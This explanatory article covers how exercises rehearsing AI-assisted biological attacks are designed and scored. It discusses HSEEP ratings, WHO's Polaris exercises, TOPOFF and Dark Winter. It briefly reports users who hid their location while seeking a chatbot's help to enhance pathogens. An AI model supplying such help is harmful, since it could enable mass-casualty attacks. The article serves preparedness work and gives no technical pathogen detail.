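# Simulation exercises and the response to AI-assisted biological attacks

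## What is a simulation exercise, and what is an AI-assisted biological attack?

A simulation exercise is a rehearsal in which people respond to an invented emergency. Governments, emergency services and international organisations hold these exercises to prepare for epidemics, industrial accidents and terrorist attacks. Many are tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through their decisions without moving people or supplies. Since 2025, a few exercises have involved a fictional outbreak that somebody started on purpose with the help of artificial intelligence (AI).

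In May 2017 the health ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, took part in a tabletop exercise in Berlin with representatives of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank. Two moderators led the discussion. *The 5C Health Emergency Simulation Exercise Package*, the German Federal Ministry of Health's kit for repeating the exercise elsewhere, describes the scenario. Each minister received a stamped postcard from Anycountry, an imaginary state that is poor and landlocked, with mountains that attract tourists. A television bulletin then reported a severe respiratory disease at a hospital there, with ten casualties and a government that would not talk about it. The ministers discussed how to get countries to report outbreaks promptly. In the next stage, set more than three weeks later, the disease had crossed a border. Later the ministers received a newspaper front page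 with the headline "Virus out of control", and the last film left the outcome open.

Exercise designers use the word "move" for one stage of such a story, after which participants discuss or decide. The bulletins, the postcard and the front page were injects, which are pieces of information that organisers give participants during play to force a decision. The virus's spread beyond Anycountry was a scripted outcome, meaning a result that designers fix in advance and participants cannot change. The organisers had made the films beforehand, so nothing the ministers decided could have prevented it.

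The write-up starts as soon as the exercise ends. The *Simulation Exercise Manual* (WHO, 2017) describes a "hot wash", a session in which participants and organisers discuss what went well and badly while they still remember it. Their comments feed into the after-action report, which records what the exercise showed and usually includes recommendations. An improvement plan should then list corrective actions, each with an owner and a deadline.

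### Tabletop, functional and full-scale exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people describe what they would do. An official may say that her ministry would get samples to a foreign laboratory within a day, but nobody present can tell whether the courier would arrive. In a functional exercise, real coordination centres respond in real time to simulated events, but the ambulances and supplies are simulated too. A full-scale exercise also deploys staff, equipment and mock patients. The US government's exercise doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), describes full-scale exercises as typically the most complex and resource-intensive type.

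| Type | What it can observe | What it cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Who believes they have authority to decide; disagreements; questions that no plan answers | Whether anyone could carry out the decisions, or how fast |
| Functional | Whether coordination centres share information, follow procedures and decide in time | Whether staff, vehicles and supplies would arrive and be enough |
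| Full-scale | Whether people and equipment reach the right place and work together there | Months of strain on staff and supplies; how a frightened public would behave |

US doctrine also includes the game, in which teams play by set rules and the designers may let the players' decisions change what happens next. According to WHO, a tabletop is the only type of exercise that needs no existing response plan. A government with no plan for an AI-assisted attack can therefore still hold a tabletop about one, but it would need a plan before it could run a functional exercise.

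Large exercises often mix the types, so size is a poor guide to what was observed in an exercise. Exercise Pegasus, held in the autumn of 2025, was the largest pandemic simulation in British history, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament (2025). Every government department took part. Its three core days, weeks apart, covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of an invented virus from a fictional island. *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* (Marsh), a paper for the board of NHS England, which runs England's health service, lists eight objectives, some of them for tabletops between the live phases. Under the plan, regional health teams could ask hospitals and other providers only to contribute to written workbooks. Such an exercise could show a good deal about how ministers decide and how information travels between London and local responders, but very little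 about whether a hospital can double its intensive care beds.

### Training, testing, exploring and persuading

The UK Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) tells planners to decide what an exercise is for before anything else. An exercise can have at least four purposes, and organisers often cite several at once.

Training gives people practice in roles that are already defined. Testing checks whether a plan works, so it requires a plan and some standard of success. Exploring looks for the difficulties in a problem that nobody has worked through. Scottish Government guidance for emergency responders covers all three, from developing staff and validating plans to exploring the response to a new risk. WHO advises keeping training separate from testing, so that staff learn their roles before an exercise and the exercise judges the procedures, not the people. The advice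 makes sense, because an evaluator who watches untrained staff fail cannot tell whether the plan was at fault.

Official guidance is less explicit about the fourth purpose, persuasion, though US doctrine lists changed perceptions among the aims of a tabletop exercise. The Berlin exercise is a fairly open example. In his foreword to the published kit, the German health minister, Hermann Gröhe, judged it very successful because it had impressed on ministers the need to invest in preparedness. He may well have been right, but his judgment concerns the exercise's effect on ministers, and the exercise did not test a plan.

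Suppose that, two hours into a tabletop exercise, health officials and police officers discover that neither group knows who should tell the prime minister that an outbreak looks deliberate. The session has gone badly as training, since the participants have practised without knowing who is responsible. If a written plan does name somebody, the session has worked as a test, because the plan has evidently not reached the people who need it. If there is no such plan, there was nothing to test, but the exercise has revealed a question that planners had overlooked. A minister who watches the session may come away willing to fund a new coordination office, but one bad hour among a dozen people is weak evidence that the office would help.

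A smooth exercise can also mislead. It may achieve a trainer's aim of leaving staff confident and well drilled, but teach the organisation nothing about its weak points. The Cabinet Office guidance suggests that planners whose exercise shows a perfect plan have wasted the chance to exercise something else.

Confusing persuasion with an exercise's other purposes does the most damage when the emergency is frightening and unfamiliar. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, argue that nightmare scenarios have hijacked policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An exercise can unintentionally add to this problem. After a day of news films and mounting death counts, participants may think the scenario is likelier than they did that morning, even though nothing in the exercise is evidence of how likely it is.

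### What makes a biological attack AI-assisted

An AI-assisted biological attack is a deliberate release of a harmful biological agent in which AI helped with planning, design or production. This includes attacks by both a lone person who put questions to a chatbot and an organised group with trained biologists and specialised software. It excludes natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, even if doctors use AI to respond to them.

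An attack can be AI-assisted even if the AI made no difference, as when an attacker asks a chatbot for something a library would have supplied. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available sources. How much uplift current systems give is a separate question, which researchers have studied in a good deal of experimental work. People clearly do look for help from AI. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) cites five cases, disclosed by the AI company Anthropic, of users who hid their countries while asking its chatbot Claude for help in enhancing pathogens or toxins.

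Discussions of AI-assisted biological attacks involve two kinds of AI system. A chatbot runs on a large language model, trained mainly on text, and answers questions typed in ordinary words with explanations or advice. A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data that predicts or proposes proteins, genomes or other biological structures. Scientists use such tools to find drugs and develop vaccines, and the makers of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The two raise different worries because a chatbot can guide a beginner, while the output of a design tool has mostly been useful to people who already know what to do with it.

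A chatbot mainly affects how many people could attempt an attack, and a design tool mainly affects how much harm a skilled group could do. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes both effects in its account of a tabletop exercise that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security charity, held at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Most of the experts there thought that only technically sophisticated groups could misuse design tools at the time, but they expected this to change as language models learned to operate the tools for users and laboratories became more automated. Some objected that AI does not supply equipment, materials or practical laboratory skill. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) reports that scientists have since shown that AI can be used to produce novel viruses.

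The distinction also matters to responders. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers may have records of what a suspect asked. But academic groups traditionally publish their tools openly, as Severance and colleagues point out, and a design tool run on someone's own computer leaves no such records. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study of US biosecurity, also treats general-purpose AI models and biological AI tools separately when discussing prevention. If an exercise's scenario states only that the attackers "used AI", participants cannot work out whom to call.

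### The tasks of a response

Responders have roughly the same jobs whatever the attackers used. AI might change some of those jobs a great deal and others hardly at all, and it can help attackers as well as responders. One participant in the Munich tabletop exercise suggested that AI might help non-state groups more with attack and states more with defence, by improving disease surveillance and outbreak modelling and speeding up pathogen analysis and vaccine development.

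| Task | What responders must do | How attackers' use of AI might change it | How responders' own AI might change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice that an unusual outbreak is under way | Probably little: patients still turn up ill | Earlier warning from surveillance data |
| Characterisation | Establish what the agent is, how it spreads and how severe it is | Past experience might be a poorer guide | Quicker analysis and better forecasts |
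| Attribution | Work out whether the outbreak was deliberate and who caused it | More possible culprits; evidence in AI companies' records | Some help in sifting evidence |
| Coordination | Keep agencies and governments working from the same information | AI companies become necessary partners | Probably little |
| Medical countermeasures | Develop, make and distribute vaccines, medicines and diagnostic tests | Existing products might not work | Faster design; trials, factories and delivery still take time |
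| Public communication | Tell people what is known and what to do, and be believed | Alarm and rumour about AI itself | Probably little |

Much of what goes wrong in an outbreak has nothing to do with technology. In the Berlin story, a government hid bad news, airlines cut off the affected region against WHO's advice, and donors were losing interest by the last film. The response to an AI-assisted attack would face all of these problems. A scenario focused only on the AI would miss them, while one copied unchanged from a natural epidemic would leave out the police investigation and the AI companies.

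Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis. An exercise could also start before anyone is ill, with a worrying report from an AI company. Participants would have to decide how to respond to an attack that might never come, which is a different skill from managing an epidemic.

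Gröhe compared the Berlin exercise to the drills that every fire brigade holds. Fire brigades have seen many fires, so they know how fast smoke fills a stairwell, and somebody on the crew will notice when a drill is unrealistic. No AI-assisted biological attack is on record, so the people who design, play or evaluate an exercise about one have no such experience to check it against. This raises the question of what they can learn from rehearsing an event that has never happened.

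## How are exercises designed and scored?

Even with no past event to go by, exercise designers can write down beforehand who should act, how, and by when, and then compare this with what players did. The US government's Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) is a detailed method for doing this. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the federal response to disasters, publishes it for states, cities, hospitals and companies. FEMA's *NIMS Alert 03-20* (2020) announced the current edition in February 2020. The programme is still running, and in a June 2026 Federal Register notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the government invited public comment on its documentation.

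### From objective to improvement plan

The design of an HSEEP exercise starts with objectives. Senior officials choose priorities based on risk assessments, existing plans and reports on earlier emergencies, and a planning team turns some of these priorities into objectives. In FEMA's example, staff in the fictional Central City must send out a public alert within 15 minutes of hearing about a chemical spill, following the city's emergency plan. The team then writes a scenario that gives players a chance to meet the objectives. If the team starts with a frightening story about AI instead, players may spend the day in discussion without doing anything that can be measured.

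Each objective maps to a capability, such as warning the public or sharing information. Exercises with different scenarios can map to the same capability, so officials can in principle track that capability from year to year. But a capability is too broad to observe directly, so planners set a capability target, which combines a critical task (a specific action), an impact (how much of the task the organisation must manage) and a timeframe. In one of FEMA's examples, responders must assess, contain and begin cleaning up a hazardous spill at one site within an hour.

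Critical tasks normally come from an organisation's own plans and procedures. This keeps the test fair, but it can also leave gaps in the plan untested. If a health department's plan never mentions the police, its planners may write no critical task about the police, and an evaluator who only follows the form may not notice that nobody called them.

Planners put all this on an exercise evaluation guide, a form that covers one objective and has space for notes and ratings. During play, evaluators record how long each task took, which decisions people made, what they asked for and whether they met the target, but they don't name individuals. FEMA's training manual for exercise planners (Idaho Office of Emergency Management copy, 2022) recommends recruiting evaluators from agencies that are not taking part, because an agency's own staff may feel pressure to favour it.

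The evaluator then gives each target one of four ratings and uses those ratings together to give one to the whole capability. FEMA's *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2020), a template for the final report, defines the ratings.

| Rating | Did players achieve the objective? | What else the evaluator saw |
|---|---|---|
| Performed without challenges (P) | Yes | No harm to other activities, no added danger to the public or responders, no breach of plans or laws |
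| Performed with some challenges (S) | Yes | The same as for P, but with room to work better or faster |
| Performed with major challenges (M) | Yes | Harm to other activities, added danger, or a breach of plans or laws |
| Unable to be performed (U) | No | Nothing further needed |

A team that gets an M has achieved its objective but caused trouble along the way. A U covers every kind of failure, including, on a strict reading, a task completed ten minutes after the deadline. The definitions therefore don't quite match the names, which suggest four steps from easy to impossible. The instructions also contain no formula for combining target ratings, so evaluators must decide how to rate, for example, two successes and one failure. The scale has spread beyond FEMA: the *Exercise Evaluation Guide Template* (2026) from the Transportation Research Board, a US research body, uses the same four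 letters.

After the exercise, evaluators piece together who did what and when. They look for the root cause of each problem by asking why an expected action did not happen, and then what caused that. The after-action report sorts their observations into strengths and areas for improvement. Under FEMA's template, each area for improvement should state only the problem, and remedies belong in the improvement plan.

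Before the report is final, the participating organisations meet to agree on its findings, corrective actions and deadlines. People are more likely to carry out actions they have accepted, and players can correct an evaluator who misunderstood what happened. The meeting also gives organisations that performed badly a say in how the report describes them.

### A worked example: sharing information on a suspected deliberate outbreak

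Suppose that a state health department wants to rehearse sharing information on a suspected deliberate outbreak. The department, times and ratings in this example are invented. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention defines this capability, information sharing, broadly as the exchange of health information between levels of government and with private companies. Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2012) used that definition in a study of real emergencies, *Use of After Action Reports (AARs) to Promote Organizational and Systems Learning*.

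"Share information" is too vague for an observer to score, because one phone call to one colleague would satisfy it. The planners therefore consult the department's emergency plan, which names three partners: the state police, the national public health agency and the health department of the neighbouring state. They then write a critical task, which is to tell each partner how many cases there are, where the patients are, why the outbreak looks deliberate and whom to contact. The target is for the department to give all four items to all three partners within two hours of a laboratory's warning that the outbreak may be deliberate.

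The department runs a functional exercise, in which controllers play the outside world. An observer in the room keeps this record.

| Time | Observer's record |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | "Laboratory" phones the duty officer with its warning |
| 10:25 | Duty officer tells the director |
| 11:05 | Staff give the national agency all four items by phone |
| 11:30 | Staff email all four items to the neighbouring state |
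| 11:40 | Nobody has called the police; a controller playing a detective phones to ask about a rumour |
| 11:50 | Staff give the detective three items but hold back patients' locations, unsure whether privacy law allows them to share these |
| 12:20 | Legal adviser approves; staff send the locations to the police |

The detective's call at 11:40 is what HSEEP calls a contingency inject. Controllers use one when players have missed an expected action, to give them another chance to take it.

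Two observers now rate the target. One, a public health official from another state, gives it an S. By noon, all three partners knew that the outbreak might be deliberate, and each had a person to call. The department withheld one item from one partner for half an hour because of legal concerns. She considers the result a success but thinks clearer guidance would have made it faster.

The other observer, a retired detective, gives it a U because the target was to get all four items to all three partners by 12:00, and the police did not have the last one until 12:20. He adds that the staff had not thought of the police until a detective phoned them. A third observer might give it an M because the department did inform its partners but delayed the police investigation by doing so late.

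The observers agree on what happened, so more careful notes would not end this disagreement. They differ over whether a partial notification counts, whether an action counts if a controller prompted it, and whether caution about the law is a fault. The planners could have settled these questions in advance by stating in the evaluation guide that a notification counts only if it is complete and unprompted. Every observer would then have to give a U. But a department that notified nobody would also get a U, and a reader who saw only the summary table of ratings could not tell the two departments apart. A good after-action report therefore includes the times the observer recorded, which are more informative than the letter rating.

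Deciding when to start the clock is also difficult, more so for a deliberate outbreak than for a chemical spill. A spill happens at a particular moment, but suspicion about an outbreak builds gradually, and an epidemiologist in the department may have had doubts about the cases since the previous evening. Starting the clock with a phone call from the laboratory makes the timing easy, but the exercise then does not test whether anyone in the department would have become suspicious without the call.

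The after-action report might list as an area for improvement that staff did not know whether they could give patients' locations to the police. The root cause is that the plan lists the police as a partner but does not cover privacy law or assign anyone to call them. A useful corrective action would have the legal office write a one-page rule by a fixed date and make one position responsible for calling the police. "Improve information sharing with law enforcement" would be a poor corrective action because no one could tell whether the department had done it.

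The same department might have done much better in a tabletop exercise. If asked what she would do, the director would probably have said she would inform the police at once. Under the training manual from the Idaho Office of Emergency Management, what players say in a discussion-based exercise counts as a player action. An evaluator could therefore fairly have given the department a P, and the privacy question might not have come up.

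### Do evaluators score consistently?

One way to test whether evaluators would give the same ratings is to have several trained evaluators watch the same part of an exercise separately and compare their scores. Published studies of this kind on HSEEP ratings are hard to find, and in many exercises the comparison is impossible because each evaluator watched something different. *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* describes exercises in which four assessors worked at once, but each covered a separate area, such as communication or logistics. They marked every expected action as performed or not, then scored how well participants had performed it from 1 to 5. Because each assessor covered a different area, nobody can tell whether a second assessor would have given the same marks.

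If whether an action happened were scored separately from how well it was done, the two observers in the worked example would agree on nearly every line of a checklist and could limit their argument to the quality of the work. The evaluation forms in *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* make a similar distinction, with a checklist of actions, a ten-point scale for quality, and open questions about the causes of failures.

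*Developing and psychometric testing of the evaluation tool for disaster exercises* reports reliability figures for a checklist that assesses how well an exercise was designed. The intraclass correlation, which measures how closely repeated scores match and equals 1 when they agree perfectly, is 0.90 in the article's text but 0.72 in one of its tables. Either would be respectable, but the checklist covers design-stage matters such as equipment, staffing and communication arrangements, which an assessor can review without time pressure. Judging what thirty people are doing in a noisy coordination centre is surely harder.

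Not all evaluators measure performance directly. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* lists questionnaires and rating scales among the most common evaluation methods. Participants' answers are good evidence of whether they found the exercise useful or felt more confident afterwards, but poor evidence of how they performed, such as whether anyone called the police.

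Ralf Beerens and Henrik Tehler, two researchers on disaster management, reviewed the literature on exercise evaluation in *Scoping the field of disaster exercise evaluation* (2016). According to a later review, *Performance in Command and Control*, they found that lessons came mainly from observation or from debriefings after the exercise. They concluded that the field had no comprehensive body of knowledge to draw on. Beerens then studied evaluation documents from the Netherlands and called for empirical research to support evaluators. Beerens, Tehler and Pelzer later pointed out in *How Can We Make Disaster Management Evaluations More Useful?* that researchers had paid little attention even to how evaluators should write their reports.

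It is hard to measure how often evaluators use measurable criteria, but their reports give some idea. Savoia and colleagues collected 91 after-action reports from a national US database. These covered real emergencies (the 2009–2010 influenza pandemic and three hurricanes), but health agencies write up exercises in much the same way. Only 67% of the reports that the researchers could analyse had any text organised by capability, although FEMA's method depends on capabilities. Over 90% of the hurricane reports had no observations about warning and informing the public, even though hurricanes call for public warnings.

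Many recommendations in these reports were too vague to act on. One agency wanted a "robust" communication plan but could not explain what the plan would contain. Many reports also lacked specific examples and an analysis of root causes. Savoia and colleagues suggest several reasons, including shortages of staff and expertise, conflicting federal lists of capabilities, political concerns, and fear that state or federal officials would use the reports to hold agencies to account. That fear is hard to resolve, because agencies have reason to write vaguely if they expect punishment for a bad rating, but little reason to write precisely if they expect no consequences.

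The reports are still useful when many are read together. Savoia and colleagues found 81 statements about problems with information sharing, 31% of which concerned sharing with outside partners, often schools and health care providers. During the influenza pandemic, one organisation's staff had no full list of the health care providers they thought they should inform. Planners could build problems like these into a scenario about a deliberate outbreak, since they would probably arise in a real one too.

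After-action reports vary elsewhere as well. Nordstroem and Johansson (2019) reviewed 17 Swedish post-exercise reports and found that most had no recommendations useful outside the organisation or beyond that exercise. In the Netherlands, Verheul, Dückers and colleagues compared the first and last evaluation reports that hospitals submitted on mass-casualty exercises. The number of items for improvement rose in six categories, fell in six and stayed the same in two. These counts are hard to interpret, because a hospital's list may grow if its staff did worse or if a sharper evaluator noticed more. The researchers called for a validated evaluation system and more study of the evaluator's role.

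FEMA expects organisations to look for trends across exercises, which only works if a rating means the same thing each time. There is little evidence that it does. A change from M to S over two years might reflect better preparation, an easier scenario or a more lenient evaluator, and an official who sees only the ratings cannot tell which.

### WHO guidance and Exercise Polaris

WHO has a harder job than FEMA because the governments it works with have very different plans, laws and budgets, so a deadline that is easy for one country may be impossible for another to meet. Researchers who studied the exercise and review reports that countries submitted for 2016 to 2019 could not analyse some variables because the reports differed so much in structure, method and content. Their article, *Simulation exercises and after action reviews*, therefore sets out general principles: a clear purpose and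 scope, the right participants, and a structured evaluation whose findings the country accepts as its own. The article also warns that if an agency stays away, the others are likely to make wrong assumptions about how the response would work. Health officials who exercise without the police, for instance, have to guess how the police would treat a hospital ward as a crime scene.

Recent WHO guidance on national exercise programmes encourages governments to replace occasional exercises with a planned series and to aim for measurable improvement, according to *National Health Simulation Exercise Programme*, by the public health network EMPHNET.

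WHO also runs international exercises. The first Exercise Polaris, in April 2025, involved more than 15 countries and over 20 health agencies, networks and other partners, according to the Saudi Medical Journal's *WHO brings countries together to test collective pandemic response* (2025). Over two days, they responded to a fictional virus spreading across the world. The aim was to test the Global Health Emergency Corps, a framework for strengthening countries' emergency workforces and sending experts and surge teams where needed.

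Polaris II followed on 22 and 23 April 2026. WHO's *Countries showcase global health emergency response and coordination capacities* (2026) reports that 26 countries and areas took part, with over 600 specialists between them, along with 25 partner agencies. Brazil, Colombia, El Salvador, Paraguay and Suriname were the five participating countries from Latin America and the Caribbean, according to PAHO's *The Region of the Americas continues to strengthen its pandemic response capacity* (2026). Each country activated its own emergency coordination structure, shared information with the others and practised bringing in extra staff, so Polaris II was closer to a functional exercise than to a tabletop exercise.

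Polaris II, a two-day exercise, could usefully test whether a message from one country's coordination centre reached the right desk in another, and how long it took. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said it had demonstrated that global cooperation "is not optional", a statement republished by the Brazilian health institute Fiocruz. Cooperation may well be essential, but the exercise could hardly demonstrate that, because everybody cooperated and there was no uncooperative group to compare them with.

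WHO's next programme, HorizonX, may bring the organisation closer to measurable targets. It is a multi-year series of exercises, and WHO has described its focus as diseases that pass between animals and people. In *Global Launch of HorizonX* (2026), which announces an event on 7 December 2026, WHO argues that countries may have plans and capacities and still not be ready to act.

WHO intends to guide the programme by the 7-1-7 benchmarks, which allow seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the public health authorities and seven days to complete the first response actions. These resemble HSEEP's timeframes but are the same for every country, which makes results from different places easier to compare. However, a two-day exercise is too short to measure a seven-day interval. Designers have to compress the timeline or begin the scenario after detection, and either way they measure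 something other than what the benchmark describes.

### Why many high-level tabletop exercises have no score

FEMA's training manual advises evaluators to use exercise evaluation guides in tabletops too, so tabletops can be rated. But organisers of exercises for ministers or senior officials often publish only a list of findings.

One reason is that they have no targets to score against. Capability targets come from plans, and senior officials often meet because nobody has written a plan for the emergency in question, as is especially likely with an AI-assisted attack. Evaluators also cannot time an action that ministers have only discussed. If the outcome is scripted, as in the Berlin exercise, evaluators cannot use the course of the fictional outbreak to judge the ministers' decisions either.

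Politics also discourages scoring. Few ministers would agree to take part if they might receive a U in front of their counterparts. Organisers who want them to speak freely usually promise not to attribute remarks to individuals, and when only one person represents each country or ministry, rating the country or ministry in effect rates that person. Finally, many of these exercises aim to explore a problem or to persuade people to take it seriously, and a score would add little to either.

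A summary takes the place of a score. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* describes tabletops in which participants first discussed their own performance in a debrief called a hot wash, and the facilitators then wrote the after-action report. This is efficient because the facilitators have heard the whole conversation, but it also means that the people who ran the discussion chose which remarks became findings.

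The organisers of a high-level tabletop may have even more influence, because they often write the scenario, choose the guests and draft the discussion questions. If they believe that governments need a new international body, their questions are likely to steer participants towards it, and they can then accurately report that participants saw a need for one. Summaries are more informative when they separate what participants decided during play from what they recommended afterwards, and when they record disagreement. The summary of the Munich tabletop on AI and biology did some of this by distinguishing the view of most experts from the objections of a few. Organisers could also have two note-takers separately list the main findings before the organisers write their own, and publish the points on which the lists differ.

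## What did the bioterrorism exercises of 2000 to 2018 show?

The best-known bioterrorism exercises were developed in the United States, several of them by the same small group of experts. Dark Winter (2001), Atlantic Storm (2005) and Clade X (2018) were tabletop exercises for senior figures, and their organisers wrote up the results as lessons and recommendations. TOPOFF, which the US government first held in 2000, was a full-scale exercise with working hospitals and health departments, so observers could see more than they could in a tabletop exercise.

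### TOPOFF: plague in Denver, 2000

TOPOFF, short for "top officials", tested US agencies with mock attacks in three cities in May 2000. In the Denver part, from 20 to 23 May, local, state and federal officials and staff at three hospitals learned that somebody had released plague bacteria at the city's performing arts centre three days earlier. The scenario used pneumonic plague, which infects the lungs and passes from person to person, though antibiotics work if patients get them early.

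*Plague on Your City* (Inglesby, Grossman and O'Toole, 2001) reports that the organisers wanted participants' decisions to drive events and wanted to give no formal notice. *Lessons learned from a full-scale bioterrorism exercise* (Hoffman and Norton, 2000) describes the exercise from inside Colorado's state health department, where staff had about eight weeks to prepare because they had received hints about the likely weekend and the possible agents. The department assigned 25 of its 1,050 employees to response teams and fitted out a command centre.

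By the end of the first day, hospitals had reported 783 cases and 123 deaths. By the end of the third, the totals were 3,700 cases and 950 deaths. The department noticed the outbreak easily but struggled to keep counting patients at Denver's 22 acute-care hospitals, because the infection-control staff who normally report cases were too busy with other work. Hospitals had too few rooms and workers to isolate the sick, and the department had too few people to trace their contacts. An executive order then confined everyone in metropolitan Denver, about two million people, to their homes.

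When people are ordered to stay home, households need fresh food within days, and essential workers need antibiotics, protective equipment and permission to go out. Hoffman and Norton concluded that a single blanket order was unlikely to succeed. Their most important lesson was that officials must put as much effort into stopping the spread of disease as into helping hospitals, because otherwise the demand for beds will not fall.

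The governor's expert committee also debated whether to give antibiotics only to people who had been close to a patient, or to include health workers, emergency crews and their families so that staff would keep coming to work. It chose the wider group, though not unanimously. Inglesby and colleagues list antibiotic distribution among the main concerns, along with officials' exhaustion and the hopelessness some of them felt.

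The two accounts disagree about whether it was clear who was in charge. Inglesby and colleagues found that leadership and authority were uncertain and that conference calls hampered decision-making. Hoffman and Norton thought lines of authority were clear but found the calls inefficient because so many people joined them. Both may be right. Colorado had passed a bioterrorism law two months earlier, so state officials may have known who had the final say and still spent hours consulting everyone else. This matters to planners because a new law can settle who decides but won't make overcrowded conference calls more efficient.

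Hospital overload is a weaker finding than it looks, because 13 of the 16 hospitals that reported cases on the first day were simulated and the exercise's controllers decided how many patients there were. It is also unsurprising that Denver could not isolate thousands of plague patients at once. But the department had weeks to prepare, and Inglesby and colleagues point out that players received data that would not have been readily available in a real epidemic, so a real response to the same outbreak would probably have gone worse.

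### TOPOFF in 2003 and 2005

Congress required a second exercise, TOPOFF 2, which ran from 12 to 16 May 2003. It simulated a radioactive "dirty bomb" in Seattle and plague in Chicago, according to a document in The Black Vault, an online archive of government papers. Chicago's officials considered a quarantine but decided against it. Instead, they used the media to urge people to stay at home and mobilised postal workers to deliver medicines, according to *Lessons emerging from mock terror strike* (2003). This approach avoided much of what had gone wrong with Denver's order, although Chicago may not have learned it from Denver.

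Federal authority was more complicated. *Too Strange to be Just Fiction*, a legal analysis of the exercise, describes three separate declarations. The homeland security secretary announced a "snow day" so that people could stay home, the president declared a disaster, and the health secretary declared a public health emergency. The last two released different kinds of federal help, so a state official had to know which one covered each request.

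TOPOFF 3, in 2005, simulated a chemical attack in Connecticut and plague in New Jersey. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration disagreed over how hospital staff should protect their breathing. According to Relias Media's *TOPOFF showdown*, they reached a compromise, which appeared only briefly on the CDC's website. One man interviewed for the article said it was still "fuzzy" whether local or federal officials made the decisions in a disaster of that size. Conference calls had slowed the response in Denver but worked better in New Jersey, where the state hospital association held one every morning to update hospitals and answer their questions.

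### Dark Winter: smallpox at the National Security Council, 2001

Dark Winter concentrated on the president's advisers and left out the hospitals. On 22 and 23 June 2001, at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, 12 people acted as the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* lists the principal designers as Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby, who both helped write up TOPOFF, and Randall Larsen and Mark DeMier of the research company ANSER.

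The disease in Dark Winter was smallpox. WHO's member states had declared it eradicated in 1980, so a new case would almost certainly be deliberate. The United States had stopped routine vaccination in 1972. *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972* (Barrett, 2006) lists the designers' main assumptions, taken from their own published account. They assumed that attacks in three cities infected 3,000 people, that each of them would infect ten more, that 30 per cent of patients would die, and that the country had 12 million usable doses of vaccine. The players knew none of this in advance and learned only what a real council might have known.

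| Day in the scenario | What players learned | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 known or suspected cases in three states | Tell the public at once; vaccinate patients' contacts and key workers, using about a million doses; send another carrier group to the Persian Gulf |
| 6 | 2,000 cases in 15 states; 300 deaths; food shortages | Let each state set its own isolation policy; obtain more vaccine from US companies and Russia |
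| 13 | 16,000 cases in 25 states; at least 1,000 deaths; no vaccine left | The exercise ended here |

On the last day, players were told to expect 17,000 more cases within 12 days, with cases rising tenfold in each later round of infection.

The sharpest dispute was over the National Guard, the reserve force that governors normally command. One adviser wanted the president to take control of it because states had begun to close their borders, but a governor objected. The attorney general answered that the question had been "settled at Appomattox", where the main Confederate army surrendered in the American Civil War. *Unprepared*, Lakoff's book on global health emergencies, reproduces the exchange.

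O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002), in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"*, concluded that leaders did not understand what a bioterrorist attack would be like, that a shortage of vaccine severely limited their options, and that federal and state priorities might conflict. They also stressed that leaders would need the public's trust. Their evidence included what players said during the exercise and what they told Congress and journalists weeks or months later, after they had had time to reflect.

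O'Toole and colleagues write that the organisers built players' decisions into the story where possible, but Lakoff argues that no decision could have averted disaster. Players could choose who got the vaccine, but the supply and the rate of spread were fixed, so the lesson that a vaccine shortage limits leaders' options was built into the design. The quarrel over the National Guard is better evidence because the players supplied the arguments, although the designers had planned to draw attention to federal and state coordination.

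### Did each smallpox patient infect ten others?

The designers of Dark Winter set the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, at ten. They had studied 34 European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973, all started by travellers, and took the 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia as their model. Lakoff argues that they chose it because it would produce a cascading crisis, not because its rate of spread was the most likely.

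People who had worked on smallpox objected. J. Michael Lane, a former director of the CDC's eradication programme, told Scientific American in *Uncertain Threat* that patients rarely infected more than two or three people, mostly through prolonged contact. He said patients are not infectious until they have symptoms, and by then they usually feel too ill to leave their beds. Fox News' *Smallpox attack exaggerated*, a commentary critical of Dark Winter, reports that CDC researchers found no reliable evidence that patients infected more than two people on average. It also cites the researchers' account of the last natural case, in October 1977, in which none of the twelve unvaccinated people who had met the patient face to face developed smallpox.

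The options open to leaders depend on the assumed transmission rate. In *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*, Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001) modelled an outbreak that began with 100 people, each infecting three others. Quarantine alone could stop it if health workers isolated at least half of the people with obvious symptoms every day. That would be hard, but it would give leaders a plan, whereas Nunn, who played the president in the exercise, told Congress that he had seen no good option once the vaccine ran out.

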